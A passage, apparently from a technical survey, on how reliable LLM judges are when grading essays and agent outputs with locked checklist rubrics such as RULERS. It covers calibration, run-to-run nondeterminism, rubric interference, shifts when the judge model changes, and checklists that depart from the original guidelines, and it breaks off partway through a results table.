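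A bundle that is equally harsh on every text doesn't change their order, and the calibration map in RULERS can correct for it by matching the scores to human ones. Calibration can't remove $c_{ib}$ in the same way, because the map has no information about which essays a particular item scores unfairly. The study of patches suggests that this term can be large, since the order of the patches changed between checklists, and a difference in overall harshness alone wouldn't have changed it.

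Locking a rubric also preserves defects unrelated to interpretation. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, 4 of the first 45 rubric files from DeepSeek V4-Flash were faulty: one was empty, two stopped partway and one repeated itself. The service had reported all four as finished normally.

Averaging over several bundles reduces these errors. If the differences between bundles are independent, the standard deviation due to the bundle is divided by the square root of the number of bundles. Gerek and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.0814, which would fall to about 0.047 with three bundles and 0.036 with five. Reducing it to 0.020, the level of the judge's own inconsistency, would take about 17 bundles. These are projections from their figures, not results of an experiment with averaged checklists.

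Token use rises in proportion to the number of bundles. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Hong and colleagues used an average of 4,812 tokens to grade one ASAP 2.0 essay with RULERS, compared with 1,421 for a single prompt containing the whole rubric. Three bundles would use about ten times as many tokens as the single prompt.

A team can combine locking with averaging by compiling three bundles, locking all three, and reporting the average score. This average is at least as repeatable as the score from one bundle, and it depends less on how any one compilation happened to turn out. Large disagreements among the three scores can also identify essays for a teacher to read. The main drawback is that the score is harder to explain, because a student who questions a grade now faces 60 items in three overlapping checklists.

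Averaging also doesn't remove an interpretation that all the bundles share. If the compiler nearly always takes "adequate evidence" to mean evidence the student has explained, that interpretation is part of $m_i$ no matter how many bundles are averaged. Compiling bundles with several different models might help, since their interpretations may differ. It might also help to have a person compare the bundle with the original guidelines before locking it.

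### RULERS and its competitors

The experiments on RULERS measure how well the final scores agree with human scores. In the January version, Hong and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 as judges on three datasets. The table gives the QWK for RULERS and for a single prompt with the full rubric.

| Judge | ASAP 2.0: prompt | ASAP 2.0: RULERS | SummHF: prompt | SummHF: RULERS | DREsS: prompt | DREsS: RULERS |
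|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4319 | 0.7276 | 0.2599 | 0.3367 | 0.3145 | 0.5206 |
| GPT-4o | 0.3500 | 0.7122 | 0.2965 | 0.3577 | 0.3649 | 0.5574 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1546 | 0.6826 | 0.0941 | 0.1464 | 0.3277 | 0.5466 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.4986 | 0.7179 | 0.3329 | 0.3954 | 0.3731 | 0.5661 |

On ASAP 2.0, RULERS made the choice of judge matter much less. The gap between the best and worst judges was 0.34 with the single prompt and 0.045 with RULERS. On SummHF, the smallest model did badly with every method.

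The other two competitors were Multi-Trait Specialization (MTS), which scores each trait in a separate call and combines the results, and AutoScore, which uses one call to extract the relevant evidence and another to score the text from that evidence alone. RULERS came first in all 12 combinations of judge and dataset, but its lead on SummHF was sometimes tiny. With Llama 3.1 70B, it reached 0.3954 and MTS reached 0.3915.

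The revised version adds WebNLG as a fourth dataset and CheckEval, the method based on yes-or-no questions, as a fourth competitor. It also calibrates every method in the same way, which makes the comparison fairer. The next table shows QWK with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 200 human-scored texts for calibration.

| Dataset | Single prompt | MTS | AutoScore | CheckEval | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
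| ASAP 2.0 | 0.5413 | 0.4955 | 0.4701 | 0.5457 | 0.7077 |
| SummHF | 0.3655 | 0.0900 | 0.0658 | 0.3891 | 0.3984 |
| DREsS | 0.3448 | 0.3380 | 0.2436 | 0.3284 | 0.5292 |
| WebNLG | 0.5608 | 0.5738 | 0.5651 | 0.5822 | 0.6135 |

The standard errors are below 0.01 on ASAP 2.0 and mostly between 0.02 and 0.03 on the other datasets. RULERS is clearly ahead on both sets of essays. Its leads over CheckEval on SummHF (0.009) and WebNLG (0.031) are too small to rule out chance. CheckEval used about a third as many tokens as RULERS on SummHF and two fifths as many on WebNLG, so it may be the better choice for texts like these.

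With the same judge, MTS and AutoScore scored much higher on SummHF in January, at 0.3219 and 0.2883. The drop to below 0.1 suggests that their results depend heavily on implementation and calibration, so the results are weak evidence of what those methods can do.

With fewer texts for calibration, RULERS scored below other methods in some comparisons. On SummHF with 50 texts, it scored 0.2814, compared with 0.3618 for the single prompt and 0.3244 for CheckEval. It still trailed both with 100 texts but scored slightly higher than both with 150. On WebNLG with 50 texts, it scored 0.5823, below CheckEval's 0.6057. This is probably because its calibration step combines many inputs and needs more data to fit them. A school with only 50 human-scored texts might do better with a simpler method.

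### Removing the locked bundle

Hong and colleagues also removed parts of RULERS to see how much each contributed. In the test labeled as removing rubric locking, the judge received the original rubric instead of the compiled bundle. The table shows the results from the revised version.

| Dataset | With the bundle | Without it | Drop in QWK | Approximate standard error of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
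| ASAP 2.0 | 0.7077 | 0.6766 | 0.0311 | 0.008 |
| SummHF | 0.3984 | 0.3405 | 0.0579 | 0.043 |
| DREsS | 0.5292 | 0.5055 | 0.0237 | 0.029 |
| WebNLG | 0.6135 | 0.5476 | 0.0659 | 0.042 |

The last column assumes that both scores are equally uncertain and that their errors are independent. Both methods graded the same texts, so the true errors are probably somewhat smaller.

All four scores fell. On ASAP 2.0, which has by far the most test texts, the drop is nearly four times its standard error, so the choice of essays is unlikely to explain it. The other three drops are between 0.8 and 1.6 times their standard errors, and any one of them could be due to chance. In the January version, the drops were 0.0291 on ASAP 2.0, 0.0226 on SummHF and 0.0394 on DREsS. These results are weaker additional evidence than drops on three new datasets would be, because most of the material is the same.

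The standard errors come from bootstrapping, which recalculates QWK on many random resamples of the scored texts, so they don't include the variation between compilations. A different bundle might have reached 0.69 or 0.72 on ASAP 2.0, and if bundles vary that much, a drop of 0.03 is weak evidence about locked bundles in general.

This test also can't isolate the effect of locking, because it removes the lock, the checklist items and the assigned evidence types together. The drop could come entirely from losing the narrow questions, which an unlocked checklist would also have. A direct test would keep the checklist format but compile a new bundle for every essay, then compare the scores with those from a single bundle used for all essays.

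Such a test might show little difference in QWK, because human agreement is an average over many texts, and averages were the most stable figures in the studies of repeated generation. Locking might still have a large effect on whether an individual student gets the same score twice.

### How much calibration contributes

In the January version, calibration had a much larger effect than locking. The table shows how far QWK fell when Hong and colleagues removed each part, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

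| Removed part | ASAP 2.0 | SummHF | DREsS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked bundle | 0.0291 | 0.0226 | 0.0394 |
| Checks on quotations | 0.0372 | 0.0091 | 0.0510 |
| Calibration | 0.4633 | 0.0555 | 0.1647 |

Without calibration, RULERS reached only 0.2643 on ASAP 2.0, well below the single prompt's 0.4319 in the same paper. It still used the locked checklist and verified quotations, so these evidently weren't enough to put the scores on the human scale.

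Calibration also explains why the final scores from RULERS are spread across the scale much as human scores are, while scores from other methods cluster in the middle. The last calibration step matches the distribution of scores to that of the human graders by design, so it would produce a similar spread for almost any judge whose scores varied enough to rank the texts. Hong and colleagues instead credit the checklist, which has the judge answer concrete items rather than rely on an overall impression.

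The January comparison with other methods is hard to interpret for the same reason. A summary table marks all the methods as calibrated, but the paper describes calibration only for RULERS and MTS. The revision resolves this by calibrating every method and reporting how much the single prompt gains from calibration.

| Dataset | Gain from calibrating the single prompt | Further gain from using RULERS | Drop when RULERS loses its bundle |
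|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.0829 | 0.1664 | 0.0311 |
| SummHF | 0.0380 | 0.0329 | 0.0579 |
| DREsS | 0.1053 | 0.1844 | 0.0237 |
| WebNLG | 0.0684 | 0.0527 | 0.0659 |

Calibration accounts for about a third of the total improvement on the two essay datasets and a little over half on the other two. Hong and colleagues conclude that calibration alone doesn't explain RULERS' advantage, and this conclusion is correct for calibration of a single score.

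The final column shows that the bundle doesn't explain most of the lead either, at least for essays, so something else in the system must. On ASAP 2.0, RULERS is 0.1664 ahead of the calibrated prompt, and removing the bundle reduces that lead by only 0.0311. On DREsS, removing it reduces a lead of 0.1844 by 0.0237. But on SummHF and WebNLG, RULERS without its bundle scores slightly below the calibrated prompt.

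The most likely explanation for the essay results is that the methods gave the calibration step different amounts of information. The competing methods gave it only the final score, while RULERS gave it a score for each trait along with essay length, confidence and other signals. Even MTS, which produces separate trait scores, could pass on only their combined value. On ASAP 2.0, the calibrated single prompt stayed at about 0.541 with either 50 or 200 texts, while RULERS rose from 0.6929 with 50 to 0.7077 with 200.

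Essay length may be the most important of these extra inputs. With 100 calibration essays, RULERS reached 0.7024 on the full ASAP 2.0 test set. Rangel and Davalos got 0.688 on a sample using length alone. The samples differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the gap is small for a system that also has 20 checklist answers for every essay.

Two more comparisons would make the source of the lead much clearer. The first is to calibrate the single prompt's score together with essay length. If agreement with human graders then came close to 0.70, the checklist would be adding little to it on this dataset. The second is to calibrate RULERS on its trait scores alone.

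### Reordered and reworded rubrics

A repeatable method should give the same scores when someone rephrases the rubric without changing its meaning. Hong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini. One variant of the rubric listed the score descriptions from lowest to highest instead of highest to lowest, and another kept the order but changed the wording. In their example, the description of a top-scoring explanation changes from "crystal clear and completely logical" to "distinct clarity and flawless reasoning".

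In the results reported in the January version, reversing the order sharply reduced QWK for the single prompt and AutoScore, most visibly on ASAP 2.0. RULERS had about the same QWK in either order, and a higher QWK than the other methods with every variant. These results appear only in a chart, so readers can't compare small differences precisely.

The insensitivity to order is plausible because the score descriptions in RULERS affect the trait scores only through the checklist answers. When the judge is given a single prompt, it chooses among the descriptions directly, so their order matters more.

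But in the January version, Hong and colleagues made the variants from bundles that the model had already compiled, so the result doesn't show whether compilation is sensitive to wording. A teacher who reworded the original guidelines would have to compile them again, and the model might write different items.

QWK also can't confirm that individual scores stayed the same, because two versions of a rubric can agree equally well with human graders overall and still give many essays different scores. The share of essays whose score changed would be more informative.

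### Repeated runs and newer judges

Hong and colleagues define reliable scoring partly as low variance between runs, but they don't repeat an identical scoring run to measure it in either the main experiments or the ablations. The January experiments used a temperature of 0, which reduces randomness without eliminating it. The evidence that RULERS is repeatable therefore comes from its design and from the tests with reordered and reworded rubrics.

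The judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 models, also date from 2024, and newer models may follow a long rubric more consistently. If so, a single prompt could narrow the gap, and the savings from a cheaper method would matter more.

Newer models still don't generate checklists consistently from one run to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the coding checklists, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the rubrics with the most mixed verdicts in *ImpossibleRubrics*. Gerek and colleagues also used a newer judge, GPT-5.4, and its scores under a fixed checklist varied little. With a better judge, the checklist accounts for a larger share of the remaining variation, which strengthens the case for keeping the checklist fixed and choosing it carefully.

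## What still varies when the rubric is locked

In the study of code patches, a judge using one fixed checklist still gave slightly different scores from run to run. This variation comes from how the model runs, what else is in the prompt, and which model is the judge.

### Temperature 0 on a shared server

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible token, and at temperature 0 the software picks the highest-scoring one, so the same prompt should produce the same answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that hosted models' answers still vary at this setting. According to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes from it, the main reason is that the server load keeps changing.

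Providers process requests from different customers together in batches to use their hardware efficiently. The size of a batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the order can change the result because computers round as they add. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, but `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. Language models usually use much less precise numbers, so their rounding differences are larger. If two tokens have almost the same score, such a difference can change which one ranks first. An essay's grade can therefore depend on how busy the service was. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that changing the type or number of processors has a similar effect.

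Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect of batching on a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, by running the same passages alone and in batches of 32. The top-scoring token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), always where the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other. Running the passages alone a second time changed nothing, so batching caused the difference. If the risk were equal and independent at every step, a 200-token answer would have about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one change. On a set of school math problems, 53.8% of a small model's solutions differed in at least one place when the batch size changed.

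When a judge explains before it answers, a different word in the explanation may change the answer, because each token depends on the ones before it. The risk is greatest for models that reason at length. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences early in their reasoning can grow until they affect accuracy.

A team that runs the judge on its own machines can prevent most of this. It can use software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, though the model then runs about half as fast. It can also store numbers in 32 bits instead of 16. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no token changes at 32 bits, which took roughly twice the memory and computation. Customers of a hosted service usually have neither option.

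A quick test can miss the effect of batch size if all its passages are the same length. Batch size had no effect on the gap between the top two scores with 512-token passages, but with 384-token passages, it changed the gap at more than half of the steps in batches of 8 or 16. A team that repeats its test texts should therefore use several lengths.

### How often an item's answer changes

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had GPT-5 answer individual checklist items for coding tasks, five times each about the same patch. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written 100 of the items and Qwen3-32B had written another 100. They called an item flaky if the five answers were not all the same, which was true of 2% of Sonnet's items and 9% of Qwen's.

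Both sets used the same judge, so the wording of the items may explain the gap. Raghavendra and colleagues credit the low rates to their instruction that each item be self-contained and cover only one thing. With 100 items in each set, though, the difference between 2 and 9 is only borderline statistically significant.

Even low rates add up over a whole checklist. If flaky items occur at random, a 20-item list would contain at least one 33% of the time at the lower rate and 85% of the time at the higher one. One changed answer can move a borderline student past a pass mark.

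*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on a larger set of yes-or-no criteria. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 cases, each with an AI output (a research report or a transcript of coding work), one criterion and a human label. Judges are scored from 0 to 100, with equal weight given to accuracy on criteria that the output meets and on criteria that it doesn't. When six judges repeated part of the coding test at temperature 1, the standard deviation of their scores across runs ranged from 0.25 points for Seed 2.0 Pro to 1.08 for Qwen3.5-27B. Many more individual answers may have changed, because opposite changes can cancel out in a total score.

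One countermeasure is to ask several times and take the majority answer. If a single call is right with probability $p$, a majority of $k$ independent calls (with $k$ odd) is right with probability

$$P_k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k}\binom{k}{j}p^j(1-p)^{k-j}$$

Taking the majority of five votes raises the probability of a correct answer to 0.94 when $p$ = 0.8 but lowers it to 0.16 when $p$ = 0.3. Voting makes answers more repeatable in both cases, though when $p$ = 0.3 the repeated answer is usually wrong.

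Both effects appeared in RuVerBench. On the coding tasks, five votes raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 4.3 points, and further votes added almost nothing. For GPT-OSS-120B, three votes raised the score by 0.6 points, but nine lowered it by 3.6. That judge was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the criteria, and its accuracy on those criteria fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five. Peng and colleagues suggest starting with three to five votes.

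Voting also does little when a judge makes the same mistakes each time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* had Qwen3-1.7B choose the better of two answers on a difficult test called LLMBar. The model's accuracy was 0.463 with one vote and 0.482 with five.

Lowering a judge's temperature can make its scores more consistent between runs. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had language models grade essays repeatedly at temperature 0.7 and then at 0. The higher temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variance between runs, depending on the judge, and one judge gave identical scores every time at 0. Average scores moved by no more than 9 points out of 1,000, so the judges didn't become noticeably harsher or more lenient.

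### Items that share a prompt

In RULERS, the judge answers all 20 items in one response. This takes much less compute than 20 separate calls, but the answer to one item can depend on which others are in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference. Its main test compares the judge's answer on each criterion alone with its answer when the other criteria are present. The table shows the results for HealthBench conversations with up to ten criteria each.

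| Judge | Criteria with the same answer both ways | Conversations with no changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.3% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% | 22% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% | 36% |

The test set apparently contained only about 50 conversations, so the figures in the last column are rough. Ordinary variation between runs can't explain the changes, because runs with different random seeds agreed at least 98% of the time. In one example, reordering the list alone reversed a verdict.

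A locked bundle fixes the items and their order, so the interference is much the same on every run. It therefore does little harm to repeatability, and repeated runs won't reveal it. It becomes visible when the set of items in a call changes. For example, if code splits the checklist in two to stay within an output limit, the answer to C09 could change even though its wording has not. A team should record how many items go into each call and in what order.

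Separate calls remove this interference, but the judge has to read the text again for every item. The benefit depends on the material. Peng and colleagues found small and mixed effects when they put several criteria into one call for research reports, which averaged about 7,100 tokens. On coding transcripts, which averaged about 49,400 tokens, putting four criteria in each call lowered Seed 2.0 Pro's performance by 15.7 points and Kimi K2.6's by 31.3 points. School essays are far shorter than either, so combining criteria probably does less harm there.

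Essay graders have a related problem called the halo effect, in which a general impression of an essay influences all of its scores. Sunkavalli measured it as the correlation between sub-scores that the essay's quality doesn't explain. Scoring each dimension in its own call reduced the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. For a RULERS bundle with four traits, one call per trait might be a reasonable compromise, but nobody has tested it on RULERS.

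Training can also reduce interference. SARA, a method proposed in the interference study, trains a judge to answer a full list as it would answer each criterion alone. On a set of science questions, SARA raised Qwen3-8B's share of fully consistent cases from 22% to 59%, but it brought no improvement for Qwen3-32B on HealthBench. SARA requires access to the model's weights, and the team has to validate the retrained judge.

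The instructions around the checklist can greatly affect how well a judge performs. On RuVerBench's coding tasks, adding a short paragraph asking for strict verification lowered Kimi K2.6's score by 9.2 points and raised Qwen3.5-27B's by 11.8. A prompt that suits one judge may therefore work poorly for its replacement.

### A new model behind the same rubric

Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting data. Twelve judges from four providers scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 essays from the original ASAP collection. The main scoring prompt for each set of essays stayed the same. On the ENEM essays, the choice of judge accounted for 32% of the variance in scores, compared with 7.8% for repeated runs.

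Five comparisons within the panel show what happened when a newer model replaced an older one from the same company.

| Change of judge | Average change in score | Change in QWK with human scores (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
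| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five changes in score were larger than chance would explain. If a school graded one year's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and the next year's with 4.6, its students would appear to have lost 133 points even if they wrote equally well. The direction of a change is hard to predict, since one Sonnet update made the grading more lenient and the next made it harsher. All the models ran on Amazon's Bedrock service, so changes in the hosting software may have contributed.

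Correlation with human scores would not reveal these shifts. It ranged only from 0.47 to 0.56 across the twelve judges, while their average scores spanned 219 points.

The judges in this study scored five broad competencies. Narrow checklist items leave less room for a judge to be harsh or lenient, so scores from a RULERS bundle might shift less when the judge changes, but they could still shift. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of three leading judges with similar overall accuracy overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding. Replacing one of these judges with another would change many item answers even if the accuracy stayed the same.

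*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found much smaller effects from new releases. Accuracy at choosing the better of two answers differed by at most 0.022 between successive MiniMax models from M2 to M2.7, and none of nine tests was statistically significant. Moving from Qwen3-1.7B to the 4B version raised accuracy on LLMBar from 0.463 to 0.617, but further increases in size brought no reliable gain.

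The two studies are compatible, because a judge that becomes harsher on everything can still prefer the same answer in each pair.

### Fixed test essays

To detect whether a provider had altered a hosted model without changing its name, Sunkavalli set aside 12 essays and had every judge score them at temperature 0 at the start of data collection, at the change of day and at the end. All 12 requests to Sonnet 4 failed after the provider classed it as a legacy model and cut off access partway through the study. The checks found no silent changes, so the study doesn't show how well 12 essays would detect one.

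For known version changes, Sunkavalli calculated how many essays a team would need. The old and new judges score the same $m$ essays, and a paired t-test compares the scores:

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average difference and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. With 20 essays, each scored three times by both judges, the test had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four largest shifts. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. If $s_d$ is 47 points, the lowest value in the study, a 19-point shift is less than two standard errors with 20 essays (standard error 10.5 points) and about four with 100 (4.7 points). The number of essays should depend on how small a shift would matter to a team's students.

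Once a test detects a shift, the team needs human-scored texts to correct it. When Sunkavalli recalibrated each Sonnet version on 100 human-scored essays, the false drop of 133 points shrank to an average of 0.1, though any single recalibration was typically off by about 7 points. The calibration map in RULERS has the same limitation, because a map fitted to one judge's answers may convert another judge's answers to the wrong part of the human scale.

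### Retired models

The old model may no longer be available for comparison. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested how consistently eight hosted models identified the structure of written prompts. The measurements ended on June 11, 2026, and the provider withdrew four of the models on July 15. By August 17, ten of the fifteen models that Sarkar had tested, tried or considered were gone. A hosted judge can be withdrawn in the same way, though the task in this study wasn't grading.

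Sarkar also couldn't verify which weights had produced a response, because the models were identified only by name. An unannounced update would have looked the same as random variation. A dated model identifier reduces this risk, but the provider can still retire the model. An open-weight model that the team stores itself stays available, though it may be a weaker judge than the best hosted model.

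### Judges that disregard the criterion

Even a perfectly stable judge may give too little weight to what an item requires. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* reports a test in which Mistral-7B reversed the HealthBench criteria and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct graded answers written by Gemma and LLaMA models. Most verdicts stayed the same when the criteria were reversed.

Usually this was because the judge decided that the answer met neither version of the criterion, as it did for 82.4% of the Gemma answers and 64.7% of the LLaMA answers. Some of these verdicts may be right. If a criterion requires the correct dose of a drug and the reversed one requires a wrong dose, an answer that mentions no dose meets neither. The low reversal rates therefore probably overstate how often the judge ignored the criterion.

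A second test avoids this difficulty by keeping the criterion and changing the answer. For each criterion, Mistral-7B wrote one answer meant to satisfy it and one meant to violate it. The judge got both verdicts right in 37.7% of 493 pairs, got both wrong in 17.8%, and gave both answers the same verdict in the rest. A judge that tossed a coin for every answer would average 25% on each of the first two results. The researchers inspected the generated answers, but some may still have been poor. Even so, the result is bad for a judge that only had to apply one criterion.

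Stronger models score much higher. On RuVerBench's research reports, where random answers score 50, Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.7. Two independent groups of human annotators averaged 94.5. On coding transcripts, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4 and the annotators scored 90.5. These scores may be somewhat inflated, because Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous criteria from the test.

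Strong judges still sometimes replace a criterion with one of their own. In one RuVerBench case, the criterion required the assistant to write to the user in Chinese. The assistant wrote in English, and DeepSeek V4 Pro marked the criterion as met because English matched the user's message. The checklist's hash would still have been correct, because it identifies the file that contained the criterion but can't show whether the judge followed it.

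A team can test this on its own checklist by editing texts in ways that should change one answer. For example, to test C09, a teacher could take an essay that explains its evidence and delete the explanations. If the judge still answers 2, it isn't applying the item as written. For larger tests, *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool released by RAND that generates sets of stress tests for a particular model and rubric.

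### What to record and rerun

Before relying on a judge, a school could have it grade 20 essays of different lengths five times each under the locked checklist, with any cache turned off. The school should then count the changed item answers as well as the changed final scores, because rounding can hide a changed answer. If the answer to an item changes often, that item needs clearer wording or several votes.

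The same essays can serve as the fixed test set. The school should grade them again before each exam session and whenever the model, the prompt or the number of items per call changes. If some of them also have human scores, the school can check whether a new judge agrees with teachers more or less than the old one did. The cost is modest, since Sunkavalli's 110,571 calls cost about $460, although a checklist judge that quotes evidence writes longer answers and would cost more per call.

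The run manifest should include the dated model identifier and, if the model is local, a digest of its weights. For every text, the school should also save the judge's full response, the item answers that code extracted from it, and a note if the code couldn't parse it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports an experiment in which pairs of judges debated their verdicts and accuracy rose by as much as 0.317. But the code counted any unparseable first response as a vote for answer A, and it saved neither the raw responses nor a list of failures, so nobody can now tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

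Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs, which was enough to repeat most of the analysis after the models were no longer available. Saving the judge's answers to each checklist item is just as useful for grading. If a school discovers that its code rounded ties the wrong way, it can recalculate every score without calling the judge again.

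## Where a fixed checklist departs from the original guidelines

If the items on a locked checklist differ from the original guidelines, a judge can apply every item correctly on every run and still give grades that the people who wrote the guidelines would reject.

### How compilation loses the intent

Compiling guidelines into a checklist can add a requirement that wasn't in the guidelines. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues describe a task in which an AI agent inspects a company's cloud services and reports security problems. A correct report only has to identify the problems, but a model-written checklist for the task also requires the report to recommend a fix, so a correct report without recommendations fails.

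Compilation can also omit criteria. *RubricBench* gives the example of a coding request that can't be carried out as stated. The human rubric required the answer to acknowledge this. The model's rubric instead listed implementation details, such as the use of specific libraries, so an honest answer failed for "missing code" and an invented solution passed. CheckEval's questions covered the most human criteria of any method tested, at 53.8%.

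Even a checklist that adds nothing to the guidelines and omits nothing from them may not reproduce the overall judgment it replaces. An essay can state a position, cite relevant evidence and explain it, yet fail to convince because its two best reasons contradict each other. The survey by Chen and colleagues reports an extreme case from legal work, where rankings based on rubric scores had a correlation of 0.150 with the true order of quality, while comparing two documents at a time reached 0.908. Pairwise comparison doesn't give a single essay a grade, though, so a school couldn't simply switch to it.

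*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that adding up items also lets an answer make up for failing a crucial item by passing easy ones. For example, a medical answer that meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria but fails the one for the correct dose scores 0.9, although a doctor would reject it.

Finally, compilation can carry over vagueness from the source. In *RubricCraft*, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who wants a Total column added to one sheet of a workbook and the other sheets left unchanged. One criterion is that no other sheet is modified. If an AI system changes the style of a header on another sheet, the verdict depends on whether the judge counts formatting as a modification. Locking the criterion preserves this ambiguity along with the wording.

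### Planted flaws and three judges

Asgari and colleagues tested how much the strictness of grading depends on the checklist and how much on the judge. They invented 12 cloud environments, each with an inventory of facts and two planted security problems. In one environment, anyone on the internet can read a folder of payroll files, and logging is off, so nobody can tell who has opened them.

Each environment had two correct reports and four flawed ones. One flawed report omitted a problem, one described a nonexistent problem, one attributed a real problem to the wrong account, and one exaggerated the consequences. In total, there were 24 correct reports and 48 flawed ones, all with known verdicts.

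One of the researchers wrote six yes-or-no checks for each environment. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote twelve, working only from the inventory. A report passed only if it met every check. The table shows the share of correct reports that passed with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge.

| How the judge used the checks | Six hand-written checks | Twelve generated checks |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no checklist | 95.8% | 4.2% |
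| One paragraph, one overall verdict | 97.9% | 4.2% |
| Each check scored 1 to 5, with at least 4 required | 95.8% | 8.3% |

Both checklists caught every flawed report in all three formats. Changing the judge made little difference. With Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, the hand-written checklist passed between 95.8% and 100% of correct reports, and the generated one passed between 0% and 4.2%. All three judges are Claude models, and judges from different companies might agree less.

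For the payroll environment, the generated checks required the report to recommend closing the folder, mention that the accounts had no resource locks, and give a remedy for every finding. A security team might welcome all of this, but a report could be correct without it.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the model. The researcher who wrote the checks knew which two problems made a report complete. The model was given an inventory that mixed those problems with minor observations, with no indication that the minor ones were optional. It also had to write exactly twelve checks, but that requirement doesn't explain most of the gap. In a larger test with 36 correct reports, the model could write anywhere from 4 to 10 checks, and the resulting set passed only 5.6% of the reports. In the first test, even the four checks that the model ranked as most important passed only 20.8% of correct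 reports.

A compiler needs to add less of its own when it starts from a detailed written rubric, and unsupported items were rare when Hong and colleagues compiled rubrics for RULERS. The risk of adding such items is greater when guidelines require a text to be "complete" without defining completeness, because the compiler then has to supply its own standard.

Removing the checklist made the judges too lenient. When asked only to decide whether a report was correct, all three passed every correct report, but Sonnet also passed every report that missed a problem, Haiku passed 83.3% of them, and Opus passed 75.0%. Well-chosen checks fixed this, though the share of correct reports that passed fell to 95.8%. Increasing the hand-written checks from two to six raised the share of reports caught missing a problem from 52.1% to 100% without lowering the pass rate for correct reports any further.

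### When one "No" fails a text

The rule that a text must pass every check makes small errors add up. If check $j$ wrongly fails a share $f_j$ of correct texts, and the errors are independent, the share of correct texts that pass a checklist of $k$ checks is

$$P = \prod_{j=1}^{k}(1-f_j)$$

If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct texts, independently of one another, then $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of correct texts pass all ten. With twenty such checks, about 36% pass. A reviewer who examined the checks one at a time might approve them all, since each passes 95% of correct texts.

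The checks' errors may not be independent. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct texts, the share of correct texts that pass all ten can range from 50%, when no two checks fail the same text, to 95%, when all ten fail the same texts. In the security reports, multiplying the separate pass rates within each environment predicted the actual pass rate to within 2 points across 12 versions of the checklist, so independence was a good approximation there.

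Allowing one "No" helps a great deal. With ten checks and a 5% error rate, the share of correct texts that pass becomes

$$0.95^{10} + 10(0.05)(0.95^{9}) \approx 0.91$$

When Asgari and colleagues applied this looser rule to the generated checklist that had passed 5.6% of correct reports, it passed 69.4% of them, with the judge's answers unchanged.

The looser rule can also pass flawed texts. In the larger test, the hand-written checks for the payroll environment caught five of six flawed reports, but four of those five failed only one check. Allowing one "No" would have passed all four, including two that described an invented public folder. The allowance is safer when several checks cover the same flaw than when each covers a different one.

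RULERS avoids this multiplication by averaging the answers within a trait. If an unjustified item gets a 0 instead of a 2, the score for a five-item trait on a scale of 1 to 6 drops by one point before rounding. But averaging can hide a serious fault, so a rubric that treats some faults as disqualifying still needs a cap or veto, as in Graph-Structured Rubrics.

### The same problem with human labels

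Asgari and colleagues repeated the test on texts that people had labeled. RAGTruth contains AI-written answers and news summaries in which annotators marked statements that the source didn't support. The RAGTruth sample had 160 texts, half of them faithful to their source. The test also used 146 summaries of chats and meetings from SummEdits, half of them consistent with the conversation. For each dataset, Opus wrote ten general checks in order of importance. The table gives the results with Sonnet as the judge.

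| Checks | RAGTruth: faithful texts passed | RAGTruth: unfaithful texts caught | SummEdits: consistent texts passed | SummEdits: inconsistent texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
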